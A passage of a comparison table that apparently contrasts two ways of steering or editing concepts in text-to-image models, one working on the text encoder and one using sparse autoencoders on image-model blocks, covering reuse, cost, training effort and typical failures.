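| Reuse across models | Any image model with the same text encoder and layer | Shown only between close relatives, such as SDXL Turbo and SDXL |
| Cost per image | Very small | Small, but an automatic outline requires generating the unedited picture first |
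| Training cost | Texts only; under an hour in one case | Tens of thousands to millions of generated images, with an SAE for each block |
| Typical failures | The attribute spreads to other subjects; a removed concept survives in another token | A deleted object moves elsewhere; later blocks or the prompt restore it; changes of shape are weak |
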